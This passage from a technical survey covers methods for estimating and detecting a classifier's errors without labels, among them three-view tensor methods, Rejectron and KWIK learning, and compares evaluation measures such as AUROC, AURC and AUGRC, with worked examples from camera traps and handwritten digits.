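Steinhardt and Liang extend the idea to any number of categories and to a single model. They assume that each input splits into three parts, called views, that are independent once the label is fixed. For each category, the model computes a score from each view and adds the three scores. For a camera trap, the views might be a picture, a sound recording and a reading from a pressure plate. These would not be quite independent within one species, because a large male may look bigger, sound deeper and weigh more.

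Write *h*ᵥ for the list of scores from view *v*, and *π* for the list of category frequencies. Let *M*ᵥ be a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average score that view *v* gives to category *i* when the true category is *j*. If the scores simply record which category each view would choose, *M*ᵥ shows how often the view confuses each category with each other one. Independence means that average products of scores split into products of averages within each category, so

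- E[*h*ᵥ] = *M*ᵥ*π*,
- E[*h*₁*h*₂ᵀ] = *M*₁ diag(*π*) *M*₂ᵀ, and similarly for the other pairs, and
- E[*h*₁ ⊗ *h*₂ ⊗ *h*₃] = Σⱼ *π*ⱼ (*M*₁)ⱼ ⊗ (*M*₂)ⱼ ⊗ (*M*₃)ⱼ.

Here (*M*ᵥ)ⱼ is column *j* of the table, diag(*π*) is a square table with the frequencies on its diagonal, and ⊗ forms every product of one entry from each list. The left sides are averages over unlabelled inputs, so a team can measure them. It can then solve for *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃ and *π* by tensor decomposition, which breaks a three-dimensional table of numbers into a sum of simple products. The diagonals of the *M*ᵥ contain the average scores of the true categories, which the team still needs to calculate the model's average loss. Two views, like two classifiers, do not determine the solution exactly. Steinhardt and Liang leave open whether two views can at least give an upper limit on the loss.

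Their theorem gives the number of unlabelled inputs needed to estimate the tables and frequencies to within *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

*m* = poly(*k*, 1/*π*ₘᵢₙ, 1/*λ*, *τ*) × log(2/*δ*) / *ε*².

In this formula, *k* is the number of categories, *π*ₘᵢₙ is the frequency of the rarest one and *τ* is the typical size of the squared scores. *λ* is small when two categories produce nearly the same scores. It is zero when the views carry no information about the label, and then no amount of data is enough. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how many pixels an image has, how the model was built or how far the new inputs differ from the training set.

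The swapped-label problem remains, because the equations don't determine which column belongs to which category. Steinhardt and Liang choose the column order that gives the model the lowest loss. The estimate is then correct if the model's scores favour the true category on average.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits altered so that each image contained three independent views, as the method assumes. To make each image, they picked a digit, chose three random pictures of it and took every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 such images, then darkened the test images by increasing amounts to make the model perform worse. Using 10,000 unlabelled test images, the method closely tracked the model's true loss. This confirms that the mathematics works in practice, but it is not evidence that natural images ever contain three independent views. Steinhardt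 and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They relax it a little by letting the views be independent within subcategories, such as different ways of writing a 4, provided that the scores contain enough information to tell the subcategories apart.

A team can also use the same equations to reduce the loss without labels. They estimate how the loss would change if they adjusted each of the model's internal numbers, and train the model accordingly. Training must start from a seed model that matches the categories to the right names, which a small labelled set can provide. It typically needs about *d* times as many unlabelled inputs as estimating the loss, where *d* is the number of internal numbers being adjusted, so this method needs much less data to measure a model's loss than to reduce it. When Steinhardt and Liang darkened the digits only slightly,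 their training made the model worse. When they darkened the digits more, training helped a great deal, and the new model did about as well as one trained on labelled images from the test distribution.

### Accuracy estimation in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods for estimating accuracy mostly replace independence with assumptions about how the data have changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common assumption that the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of daytime and 75% of night-time photographs, and night-time photographs make up 20% of the labelled set but 60% of a new batch. Reweighting the labelled photographs to match the new mix lowers the estimated accuracy from 91% to 83%, but this is correct only if the night-time photographs in the new batch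 are no harder than the old ones. Other methods use the model's confidence, its agreement with other models or the frequencies of its answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) calls these signals empirical heuristics, which become unreliable under shift because they come from the model being tested, and it adds evidence from a large general-purpose model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that a radar system's average confidence predicted its error rate less well as the frequencies of its answers moved away from those in training. A method that used the label frequencies from training as a fixed reference was usually off by less than ten percentage points, though it presumably depends on those frequencies still being roughly right. These estimates are often useful,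 but a guarantee requires knowing what kind of change has occurred.

### A rule from a known class

The second kind of assumption gives guarantees about individual inputs. Suppose a species lives at every altitude between two unknown limits and nowhere else, and a classifier must say whether it lives at a given site. Surveys have found it at 900 and 1,300 metres but not at 400 or 2,000. Any site between 900 and 1,300 metres must therefore be inside the range, and any site below 400 or above 2,000 must be outside it. Sites between 400 and 900 metres, or between 1,300 and 2,000, could be either. A classifier that declines to answer in those two zones and follows the surveys elsewhere makes no errors.

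In this case the team can tell where to decline without any unlabelled sites, but it needs them if the surveys found the species nowhere. The whole range must then lie in a single gap between surveyed altitudes, but it could be any of the gaps, and declining in all of them would mean declining almost everywhere. Suppose the team has 1,000 unlabelled sites. It can decline just in the gaps that contain more than ten of them and answer "absent" everywhere else. Since the range fits inside one gap, at most ten of those answers are wrong.

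Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turn this reasoning into a general method. Training inputs come from a distribution *P* and test inputs from a distribution *Q*, which may be completely different. The labels of both follow one unknown rule, which belongs to a known class *C*, such as all possible altitude ranges. The classifier *f* also comes from *C*. The method, called Rejectron, takes *n* labelled training inputs and *n* unlabelled test inputs and proceeds as follows:

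1. Choose the rule *f* in *C* that makes the fewest errors on the training inputs.
2. Search *C* for a rule that agrees with *f* on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If the rule disagrees with *f* on more than a share *ε* of the test batch, decline every input on which the two differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and give *f*'s answer on every input not yet declined.

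The search resembles the one used to compute proxy risk, which maximizes a check model's disagreement with *f*, subject to a penalty. Here the penalty for one disagreement on the training set exceeds the gain from disagreeing on the whole test batch.

The limit on errors holds because the true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2, since it is in *C* and fits all the training labels. When the search stops, no candidate disagrees with *f* on more than a share *ε* of the test batch, counting only inputs that the method still answers. The true rule's disagreements with *f* are exactly *f*'s errors, so *f*'s errors on those inputs also make up at most a share *ε* of the batch.

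The method also never declines a training input, because every rule it uses agrees with *f* on those inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction *ε* of the test batch, so there are fewer than 1/*ε* rounds. With so few rounds, the set of accepted inputs is fairly simple, and a simple set that contains all the training inputs provably also contains most fresh inputs from *P*.

### The two guarantees

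Goldwasser and colleagues bound two quantities together. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

- the chance that *f* answers an input from *Q* and is wrong is at most 2*ε*\*, and
- the chance that the method declines an input from *P* is at most *ε*\*,

where

*ε*\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/*δ*) / *n*.

Here *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of *C*, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in *C* can label in every possible way. For altitude ranges, *d* is 2, because a range can include both, just one or neither of two altitudes, but it can't include the lowest and highest of three altitudes without the middle one.

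With *d* = 2, *δ* = 5% and 10,000 inputs of each kind, the bound allows the method to make errors on up to 26% of test inputs and to decline up to 13% of inputs like the training ones. With a million of each, the figures are about 3.1% and 1.5%. These are worst-case limits, and actual results for such a simple class would be much better. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, *ε*\* is above 1 until *n* exceeds 150 million, so the formula gives no useful limit for a large neural network trained on a realistic number of images.

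The guarantee limits how often the method declines inputs from *P*, even though the team cares about *Q*, because no limit of that kind can hold for *Q* when every new input might be unlike anything in the training set. The share declined from *Q* is at most the share declined from *P* plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest share of inputs one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If the method declines 2% of familiar photographs, and 10% of a new batch comes from a new habitat, it declines at most 12% of the batch.

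As an error detector, Rejectron leaves *f* unchanged and returns a list of inputs to distrust. The theorem limits the errors missing from this list, but it limits false alarms only where test inputs resemble training inputs. If all the new sites lie between 1,300 and 2,000 metres, the method may decline all of them even if *f* is right about every one. A user can therefore conclude that the accepted answers are mostly right, but not that the declined ones are mostly wrong.

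This guarantee needs more data than ordinary learning does. When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the limit on errors shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, so halving it takes about twice as many labelled inputs. Here it shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), so halving it takes about four times as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

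Noise weakens the guarantee further. If the best rule in *C* is wrong on 2% of both the training labels and the test labels, no method can guarantee that the error rate on *Q* and the rate of declining on *P* will both be below √(0.02/8), or 5%. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that this kind of learning may be especially hard where classifiers can't reach a low error rate.

### An experiment with handwritten letters

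Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on eight lowercase letters. They trained a classifier on 56,000 images, then found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a single pixel changed slightly. The first test batch was half near-copies and half ordinary letters. In the second batch, capital letters replaced the near-copies.

The simplified method trains an extra model to tell training images from test images, and declines to classify images that clearly belong to the test batch. With a suitable threshold, it declined few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it classified in either batch.

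They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training when to decline. SelectiveNet's reported error rate was 0.81% on the batch with capitals and 76.78% on the batch with copied mistakes. The second figure probably counts only the copies, since ordinary letters made up half the batch. SelectiveNet fixes its rule for declining before it sees any test images, so an attacker who finds one accepted mistake can repeat it thousands of times. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, and the suspicious number of copies can be detected only by looking at the unlabelled batch as a whole.

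### The cost of computing

Each round of Rejectron searches *C* for the best rule. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this search to an ordinary training problem. They label each training input with *f*'s answer and count it *n* + 1 times, label each remaining test input with the opposite of *f*'s answer and count it once, and look for the rule that makes the fewest errors on the combined set. Software that always finds such a rule would make the method efficient. But the artificial labels may not follow any rule in *C*, and finding the best fit to such labels is intractable even for some very simple classes. A team can use standard training software instead, but then loses the guarantee.

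*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) presents a less demanding method called Slice-and-Dice. It groups the inputs by *f*'s answer. Within each group, it trains further classifiers to pick out test inputs but almost no training inputs, and it declines to answer on the inputs they pick out.

Kalai and Kanade show that the split is necessary with an example of four points on a circle. Suppose the rules in *C* are lines through the centre, with one category on each side. The training inputs are a point *u* and the opposite point −*u*, and the test batch also contains another opposite pair, *v* and −*v*. The labels of the first pair do not determine those of the second, so the method must decline *v* and −*v*. But no line through the centre has *u* and −*u* on one side and *v* and −*v* on the other, because every such line separates opposite points. If the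 method looks only at points to which *f* gives the same answer, one point from each pair remains, and a line can separate these two points.

Kalai and Kanade prove that learning with these two guarantees is exactly as hard as reliable learning, in which a learner must avoid nearly all errors of one type, such as false positives, when the labels contain noise. There is good evidence that reliable learning is harder than ordinary learning without noise. Conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions at once, such as "large and striped and hoofed", are easy to learn in the ordinary setting. But an efficient method for learning them that also declined when appropriate on arbitrary test inputs would make it possible to efficiently learn rules made of several conjunctions joined by "or", a problem that has been open for decades.

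### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes a learner that either rejects the test distribution as a whole or accepts it and supplies a classifier with an error of at most *ε* on it. The learner must accept if the training and test distributions are the same, which stops it from rejecting everything. The paper gives efficient algorithms for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The algorithms make no assumption about the test inputs, but the training inputs have to follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions.

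A decision about a batch looks much easier than a decision about each input, just as estimating accuracy is easier than listing errors. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that the two are equally hard, up to a reasonable amount of extra computation, if the algorithm has to work for every possible training distribution. Suppose an algorithm can make batch decisions. Whenever it rejects a batch, it has in effect told test inputs from training inputs, and this gives a slight ability to tell single inputs apart. By applying the algorithm again and again to parts of the data, one can strengthen that ability and divide all inputs into three kinds of region:

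- regions where the algorithm accepts, in which its classifier is accurate;
- regions that contain mostly test inputs, where the new method declines;
- regions that contain very few test inputs, where any answer will do because errors there hardly matter.

This doesn't make an accuracy estimate as informative as a list of errors. The construction requires an algorithm that works on every pair of distributions, and it uses a different classifier in each accepting region rather than one fixed *f*. The equivalence also means that hardness results for individual decisions apply to batch decisions. Even for halfspaces, an efficient method that works for every training distribution is unlikely to exist. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test batch.

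The other way around the problem is to assume that the training distribution is known, and progress there has been quick. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) train a classifier, then repeatedly look for a region where test inputs are far more common than training inputs among those given the same answer. The classifier declines to answer in each region they find. For rules made of *s* conjunctions joined by "or", on *N* yes-or-no features with all combinations equally common in training, the running time had been roughly *N* to the power √*s*. They reduce the exponent to the order of (log *s*)², close to what ordinary learning needs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the same approach to imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's actions and may stop when conditions have changed too much.

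These results all concern training inputs far simpler than photographs. They show which combinations of assumptions, data and computing time can support a guarantee, but a field team couldn't yet apply their bounds to a camera-trap network.

### Never being wrong

The methods above may make a few errors and may decline as many unfamiliar inputs as necessary. The KWIK game, which Taylor and colleagues discuss for inductive ambiguity identification, reverses both conditions. In the original version, from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), an adversary picks the target function from a known set *H* and also chooses the inputs. The learner loses if it makes a prediction that is off by more than *ε*, which may happen with probability at most *δ*. It can answer "I don't know" only up to a fixed limit of *B*(*ε*, *δ*) times, however long the game lasts. The outputs it observes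 after those answers may contain noise.

If the set of hypotheses *H* is finite and there is no noise, a learner that predicts only when all its remaining hypotheses agree will say "I don't know" at most |*H*| − 1 times, because the correct answer eliminates at least one hypothesis each time. Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar that has one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. With ten regulars, there are 10 × 9 = 90 hypotheses about who is who, so the owner says "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings. An owner who simply memorised the result for each group of customers might have to say it 1,024 times.

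Noise raises the number of observations a learner needs. To predict a biased coin's chance of landing heads to within *ε*, with a risk of failure of at most *δ*, it needs (1/(2*ε*²)) ln(2/*δ*) observations. Predicting it to within five percentage points with a 5% risk of failure takes 738.

The KWIK learner receives a new label every time it declines. Rejectron receives none after training, but it sees the whole test batch before deciding what to decline. This difference matters even for altitude ranges, because an adversary who presents one site at a time can always choose an altitude between the highest site known to be inside the range and the lowest site known to be above it. Each label shrinks this gap without closing it, so the learner might have to say "I don't know" forever. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such simple classes are impossible to learn in the KWIK setting, although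 their own method can handle them.

Requiring certainty can also make a learner abstain far more often than it would err if it were allowed to guess. When the target is a conjunction of *n* yes-or-no features, a learner that may make mistakes can guess "false" whenever it is unsure and make at most *n* + 1 mistakes in total. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times before it has seen enough negative examples to be sure. With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may have to request around a million labels.

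## How each goal is evaluated

The choice of metric affects how well a method that uses unlabelled data appears to perform. A method that finds half of a classifier's errors without correcting them shows no benefit in an experiment that records only test error, and some detection scores go up when the classifier gets worse.

### Testing error reduction

To test whether unlabelled data reduces a model's test error, researchers usually take a fully labelled data set and hide most of the labels. They train one model on the remaining labelled examples and the unlabelled inputs, and another on the labelled examples alone, then compare their test errors. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) argue in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* that such experiments often overstated the benefit of unlabelled data.

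Oliver and colleagues' main concern is the baseline, the model trained only on the labelled data. Some papers left it out, and others may not have tuned it well. Two papers that apparently used the same network reported baseline accuracies up to 15 percentage points apart. Oliver and colleagues therefore gave the baseline and every semi-supervised method the same budget of 1,000 trials for choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, an earlier paper reported that one method cut the error from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new test, the same method cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%. The networks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a weak baseline probably explains much of the larger gain.

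Unlabelled data still lowered the CIFAR-10 error in these tests, to 17.78% with pseudo-labelling and 13.13% with the best method. But a network first trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of other photographs, reached 12.09% with the same 4,000 labels and no unlabelled images. A team that wants fewer errors should therefore also compare its method with this alternative wherever a suitable labelled collection exists.

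The stated number of labels should include those used for tuning. In many experiments on the SVHN house-number dataset, researchers trained on 1,000 labels but chose hyperparameters using a validation set of about 7,000 more. In practice, a team with 8,000 labels would train on most of them. A team with only 1,000 might set aside 100 for validation. A 15% error rate measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 points on 7,000 images. The smaller set could easily hide the difference of less than five points between pseudo-labelling and the best method on CIFAR-10.

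This uncertainty matters because unlabelled data can also make a classifier worse. *Robust Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification by Implicit Constraints* (Krijthe and Loog, 2015) discusses a proposed safeguard, in which the team would use the unlabelled data only if cross-validation showed that it significantly lowered the error. Cross-validation repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest. With few labels, however, the difference has to be very large to count as significant, so the team would often discard useful data.

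Hiding labels also makes the unlabelled data unusually convenient, because every hidden image belongs to a known category. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to tell ten people's faces apart and adds a large unlabelled collection of random faces, almost none of which belong to those ten people. They found that semi-supervised methods can do much worse when the unlabelled images contain a different mix of categories. A test for camera traps should therefore include unlabelled photographs of animals that the classifier has no category for.

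A random split of camera-trap photographs can also make the test too easy, because near-identical pictures of the same animal may end up in both the training and test sets. Jeon and colleagues (2026) largely avoid this by testing each model on photographs taken after its training period.

In *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance*, Loog, Krijthe and Jensen (2015) question whether test error should be the only measure. They trained two simple kinds of classifier on eight data sets, using between 4 and 100 labels and up to 2,048 unlabelled examples, and averaged each result over 1,000 random draws. One method adjusted the category averages so that together they matched the average of all the data. In the 16 experiments with the simpler classifier, this method clearly lowered the error in at least six and significantly raised it in at least three, but the log-likelihood, which measures how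 probable the trained model makes the test data, improved in every experiment.

Loog and colleagues recommend reporting the error rate together with the quantity that training optimises, such as the log-likelihood, because an improvement in that quantity means the model has moved closer to the one that full labels would give. This helps in understanding a method, but a field team needs its animals identified correctly, so a better log-likelihood can't make up for more misidentified animals.

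### Testing error detection

To test a detector, the experimenter trains a classifier *f*, freezes it and stores its answers to a test batch. Comparing these answers with the batch's labels shows which answers are wrong. Because *f* is frozen, every detector in the comparison has the same errors to find. The detector must not have access to the labels until it has produced its list or scores.

The experimenter should also state whether the detector had access to the test inputs beforehand. The softmax baseline scores each photograph separately, whereas Chen and colleagues train their ensembles on the batch they are about to check. This is legitimate, since a team with a new batch has the photographs, but the results then apply only to that batch. A team that wants to score each new photograph as it arrives needs a second test on photographs the detector has not trained on. Chen and colleagues'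 comparison is also slightly uneven in this respect, because the proxy-risk check model learned from separate unlabelled images only on the digit tasks.

A detector may work on one kind of error and fail on another, so the test should contain several kinds. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues included in their benchmark ordinary test images, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar subtypes of known categories, images from new hospitals and camera locations, and objects from new categories.

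The test set also needs enough errors. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so if a classifier gets ten of 1,000 test images wrong, each one determines a tenth of the score. A test set of that size is large enough to measure the classifier's 99% accuracy fairly precisely, but too small to compare two good detectors.

### Wrong reference labels

Mistakes in the labels distort detection scores much more than they distort test error. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and the annotators mislabel 20 photographs at random. The classifier will have got about 19 of those 20 right, but the experimenter will count them as errors. The experimenter will then record about 69 errors and measure a test error of 6.9% instead of 5%.

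Suppose a perfect detector lists exactly the 50 real errors. Its measured recall is 50/69, or 72%. If it ranks all 50 above every other photograph and orders the rest at random, its measured AUROC is about 0.86. The problem gets worse as the classifier improves. With ten real errors and the same 20 wrong labels, a perfect list has a measured recall of about one-third.

However, annotators' mistakes are not random. If an annotator and the classifier both mistake a hyena for a jackal in a dark photograph, the classifier's answer is counted as correct, and a detector that flags it is counted as raising a false alarm. The annotations may also be incomplete, as in Fergus's test, where many of the apparent false positives were animals the annotators had not marked.

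Researchers can have a second person recheck doubtful labels. But if they recheck only the flagged photographs, they will correct some flags wrongly counted as false alarms without finding any errors the detector missed, which makes the detector look better than it is. They should also recheck a random sample of the unflagged photographs. Labels can also be unreliable because two categories overlap too much. Jaeger and colleagues dropped one of two vehicle categories from a test based on CIFAR-100 for this reason.

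### Scoring a list

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs, and we rank its answers from most to least confident. Only the answers at ranks 7 and 10 are wrong, so its accuracy is 80%.

If the detector returns a list, F1 combines its precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If *W* is the set of errors and *R* is the list, F1 equals 2|*W* ∩ *R*| / (|*W*| + |*R*|), where *W* ∩ *R* is the set of errors on the list. A list that contains only the answer at rank 10 has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, so its F1 is 0.67. A list of the last four answers has a precision of one half and a recall of 1, so its F1 is also 0.67. A team might still have good reason to prefer one of them, because the first misses an error and the second includes two false alarms.

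Calculating F1 for a detector that produces scores requires a threshold. The best threshold here gives an F1 of 0.67, but finding it requires the hidden labels. An experimenter who expected a 20% error rate from earlier data would flag the two least confident answers, at ranks 9 and 10, and get an F1 of 0.5.

There are several ways to choose a threshold without test labels:

- **Use old labelled data.** Jaeger and colleagues tried an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the chance of exceeding a chosen error rate below *δ*. They set the limit at an error rate of 15% among accepted answers. They call it an open problem to give such guarantees under unknown shifts.
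- **Fix the number of flags.** A team that can check 100 photographs flags the 100 most suspect ones. This works under any shift, but doesn't limit the errors that remain.
- **Estimate the error rate of the new batch.** If a method that uses only unlabelled data estimates that 27% of the answers are wrong, the team flags the most suspect 27%. When the estimate is right, the list is as long as the number of errors, so precision, recall and F1 are all equal. They may all be low if the ranking is poor.

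### Scoring a ranking

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold by comparing each wrong answer with each right one. The ten photographs give 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. The error at rank 10 has lower confidence than all eight right answers, and the error at rank 7 has lower confidence than six of them. The wrong answer therefore has the lower confidence in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

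A risk-coverage curve instead shows what happens as the system accepts more answers. Coverage is the share of inputs whose answers it accepts, and the curve plots the selective risk at each level of coverage:

selective risk = (errors among accepted answers) / (number of accepted answers).

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a second quantity with a different denominator:

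generalised risk = (errors among accepted answers) / (number of all inputs).

The selective risk is the chance that the system is wrong about a patient whose scan it has accepted. The generalised risk is the chance that it will both accept a new patient's scan and get it wrong. Both definitions also allow errors to have weights other than one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing other weights because plain accuracy is often unsuitable when some categories are much rarer than others, or when a model labels individual pixels.

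The next table gives both risks for the ten photographs.

| Answers accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| Average over the ten cut-offs | | 0.058 | 0.050 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk, and the area under the generalised curve (AUGRC) is the average generalised risk. Lower is better for both.

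The exact values depend on how the area is calculated. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives an AURC of 0.048 instead of 0.058. The same convention gives an AUGRC of 0.040. The difference is large only because there are so few photographs.

Ties can distort results in large test sets too. Jaeger and colleagues found that one existing program put answers with equal confidence in an arbitrary order, which added noise. If a network gives 40% of its answers a confidence of exactly 1, its risk-coverage curve has no point below 40% coverage. Another program counted this missing stretch as free of errors, which favoured methods that gave many answers the same top score. Jaeger and colleagues' program instead extends the last measured risk to zero coverage.

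### Correcting one error

Suppose a developer retrains the classifier, and it now gets the photograph at rank 10 right. Everything else stays the same, including its confidence in every answer.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| AURC | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| AUGRC | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.667 |

The new classifier is better by any practical standard, because it makes no more errors than the old one at any cut-off, and fewer when the system accepts all ten answers. But its AUROC is much lower, because the error at rank 10, which was the easy one to detect, is now a right answer with very low confidence. The remaining error, at rank 7, has lower confidence than only six of the nine right answers.

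Jaeger and colleagues warned that when two classifiers make different errors, AUROC can favour the one whose errors are easier to detect. Average precision, another common summary of a ranking, has a similar weakness. They report that when errors are the category to find, it is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier still gets many answers wrong.

Counting pairs shows how AUGRC combines the two goals. In a test set of *N* inputs, an error at rank *r* is among the accepted answers at *N* − *r* + 1 cut-offs. This is also the number of answers at rank *r* or below, which consist of the error itself, any less confident right answers and any less confident errors. Adding this up over all *E* errors gives

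AUGRC = [*M* + *E*(*E* + 1)/2] / *N*²,

where *M* is the number of pairs in which the wrong answer has more confidence than the right one. Since there are *E*(*N* − *E*) pairs in total, *M* = (1 − AUROC) × *E*(*N* − *E*).

Before the correction, *M* and *E* are both 2, so the AUGRC is (2 + 3)/100. Afterwards, *M* is 3 and *E* is 1, so the AUGRC is (3 + 1)/100. The ranking part worsened by 0.01 and the error part improved by 0.02.

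The formula also shows that AUROC is safe to use if the classifier is frozen. *E* and *N* are then the same for every detector, so AUROC and AUGRC always rank the detectors in the same order. AUROC becomes misleading only when a method changes the classifier's answers.

### What a combined score hides

A new classifier whose only error is at rank 6 has an AUGRC of 0.05, the same as the original classifier with errors at ranks 7 and 10. The new classifier makes half as many errors, but its AUROC is only 0.56. From the AUGRC alone, a developer could not tell whether the new classifier had improved on error reduction or on error detection, or even that anything had changed.

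Something very close to this happened in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments. On the SVHN house numbers, a vision transformer, a type of network they had taken already trained on other images, had a test error of 2.7%, while a small convolutional network had 3.9%. But the transformer's AUROC was 88.1%, against 92.9% for the small network. For a large test set with error rate *e*, the formula becomes approximately

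AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *e*(1 − *e*) + *e*²/2,

which gives 0.0035 for the transformer and 0.0034 for the small network. The transformer made about 30% fewer errors, but the combined score is almost the same because its confidence separated them less well.

On CIFAR-100, nearly all of the improvement in AUGRC came from higher accuracy. The transformer raised accuracy from 73.3% to 91.6% and AUROC from 87.3% to 90.3%. By the formula, AUGRC falls from 0.061 to 0.011. It would have fallen only to 0.055 if accuracy had not changed. Jaeger and colleagues also attribute the transformer's advantage on most of their data sets to better accuracy.

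They nevertheless recommend a combined score, AURC, as the main measure because it reflects the rate of silent failures, which are wrong answers that the system accepts. With a single score, researchers don't have to decide how to weigh a gain in accuracy against a gain in AUROC. The choice of measure also affects which methods appear best, since ranking them by AUROC gave a substantially different order.

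On camera-trap photographs from new locations, for instance, the softmax baseline had an AURC of 0.070. Averaging over runs with random parts of the network switched off gave 0.066, and ConfidNet gave 0.144. ConfidNet therefore let through more silent failures on average, but these figures don't show whether its classifier or its ranking caused the difference.

### Objections to AURC

Traub and colleagues criticise AURC for counting confident errors too heavily. Three of them had also co-written the paper by Jaeger and colleagues that recommended the measure. In the ten-photograph example, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the AURC, and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010. With AUGRC, the same errors add 0.10 and 0.01, and the contribution falls by 0.01 from each rank to the next.

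This weighting can reverse which of two detectors scores higher, even when both check the same frozen classifier. Suppose the first detector ranks the two errors 1st and 10th, and the second ranks them 4th and 6th.

| Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.44 | 0.174 | 0.12 |

The first detector orders more pairs correctly, but its AURC is much worse. Traub and colleagues require a good measure to improve whenever accuracy or the ranking improves while the other stays fixed. AURC fails this requirement, and so does AUROC, because it ignores accuracy. Traub and colleagues also mention an F1-based summary that gets worse as accuracy rises above about 56%.

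Because AURC gives heavy weight to confident errors, wrong reference labels also distort it more. If an annotator mislabels the photograph at rank 1, the original classifier's AURC rises from 0.058 to 0.351, while its AUGRC rises from 0.05 to 0.15. A classifier is often most confident about clear photographs, so one mislabelled clear photograph can affect AURC more than several real errors.

Researchers have tried to separate ranking from accuracy by subtracting the lowest AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy from its actual AURC. Traub and colleagues cite several studies showing that the difference, called excess AURC, still depends on accuracy. Li and colleagues reported excess AURC in their results for training consistency, so part of the improvement they found may not reflect a better ranking.

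Traub and colleagues compared the measures using 13 confidence scores on six data sets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of the six. The choice of measure therefore matters in practice, but which ranking is right depends on whether one accepts their requirements.

One can reasonably reject the requirement that only the number of misordered pairs matters. If a clinic lets the system decide alone on the most confident 10% of scans and has a doctor read the rest, an error at rank 1 is far worse than two errors at ranks 4 and 6. AURC reflects this clinic's priorities better than AUGRC, and the selective risk at 10% coverage matches them exactly. Traub and colleagues agree that a particular application should use a particular threshold, and they intend AUGRC for researchers comparing methods without a specific use in mind.

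AUGRC has limitations too, since it averages over every level of coverage, including levels that no user would choose. It also gives errors and misordered pairs fixed relative weights, although the right weights depend on how much time or money it takes to check an answer. Generalised risk at a single threshold can be misleading unless the coverage is also stated, because a system that declines every input has a generalised risk of zero.

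### Measures used in 2025 and 2026

Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 measure also separates the two goals, by calculating how far a system falls short of perfect flags. In the ten-photograph example, accepting nine answers gives an accuracy of 8/9 both before and after the correction. Before the correction, 8/9 was the best possible accuracy because the classifier had only eight right answers. Afterwards it has nine, so the best possible accuracy is 100% and the system falls short by 11 percentage points. Reporting this shortfall beside the test error shows that the classifier improved and that its ranking now has more room to improve.

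AUROC is still used when the model is fixed, as in Khan and T's 2026 experiments with rounded copies of a language model. They tested every score on how well it detected the same copy's errors, so the AUROCs are comparable. If a method retrains the model, the model's test error needs to be reported as well.

### Two test protocols

The two goals share some testing requirements, but an experiment designed for one usually omits something needed to test the other.

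| | Error reduction | Error detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Changes during the experiment | Frozen, with its answers stored |
| Labels | A stated number, including those used for tuning | Training labels for the detector; test labels hidden until scoring |
| Unlabelled data | A realistic mix, including inputs outside the known categories | A statement of whether they include the test inputs |
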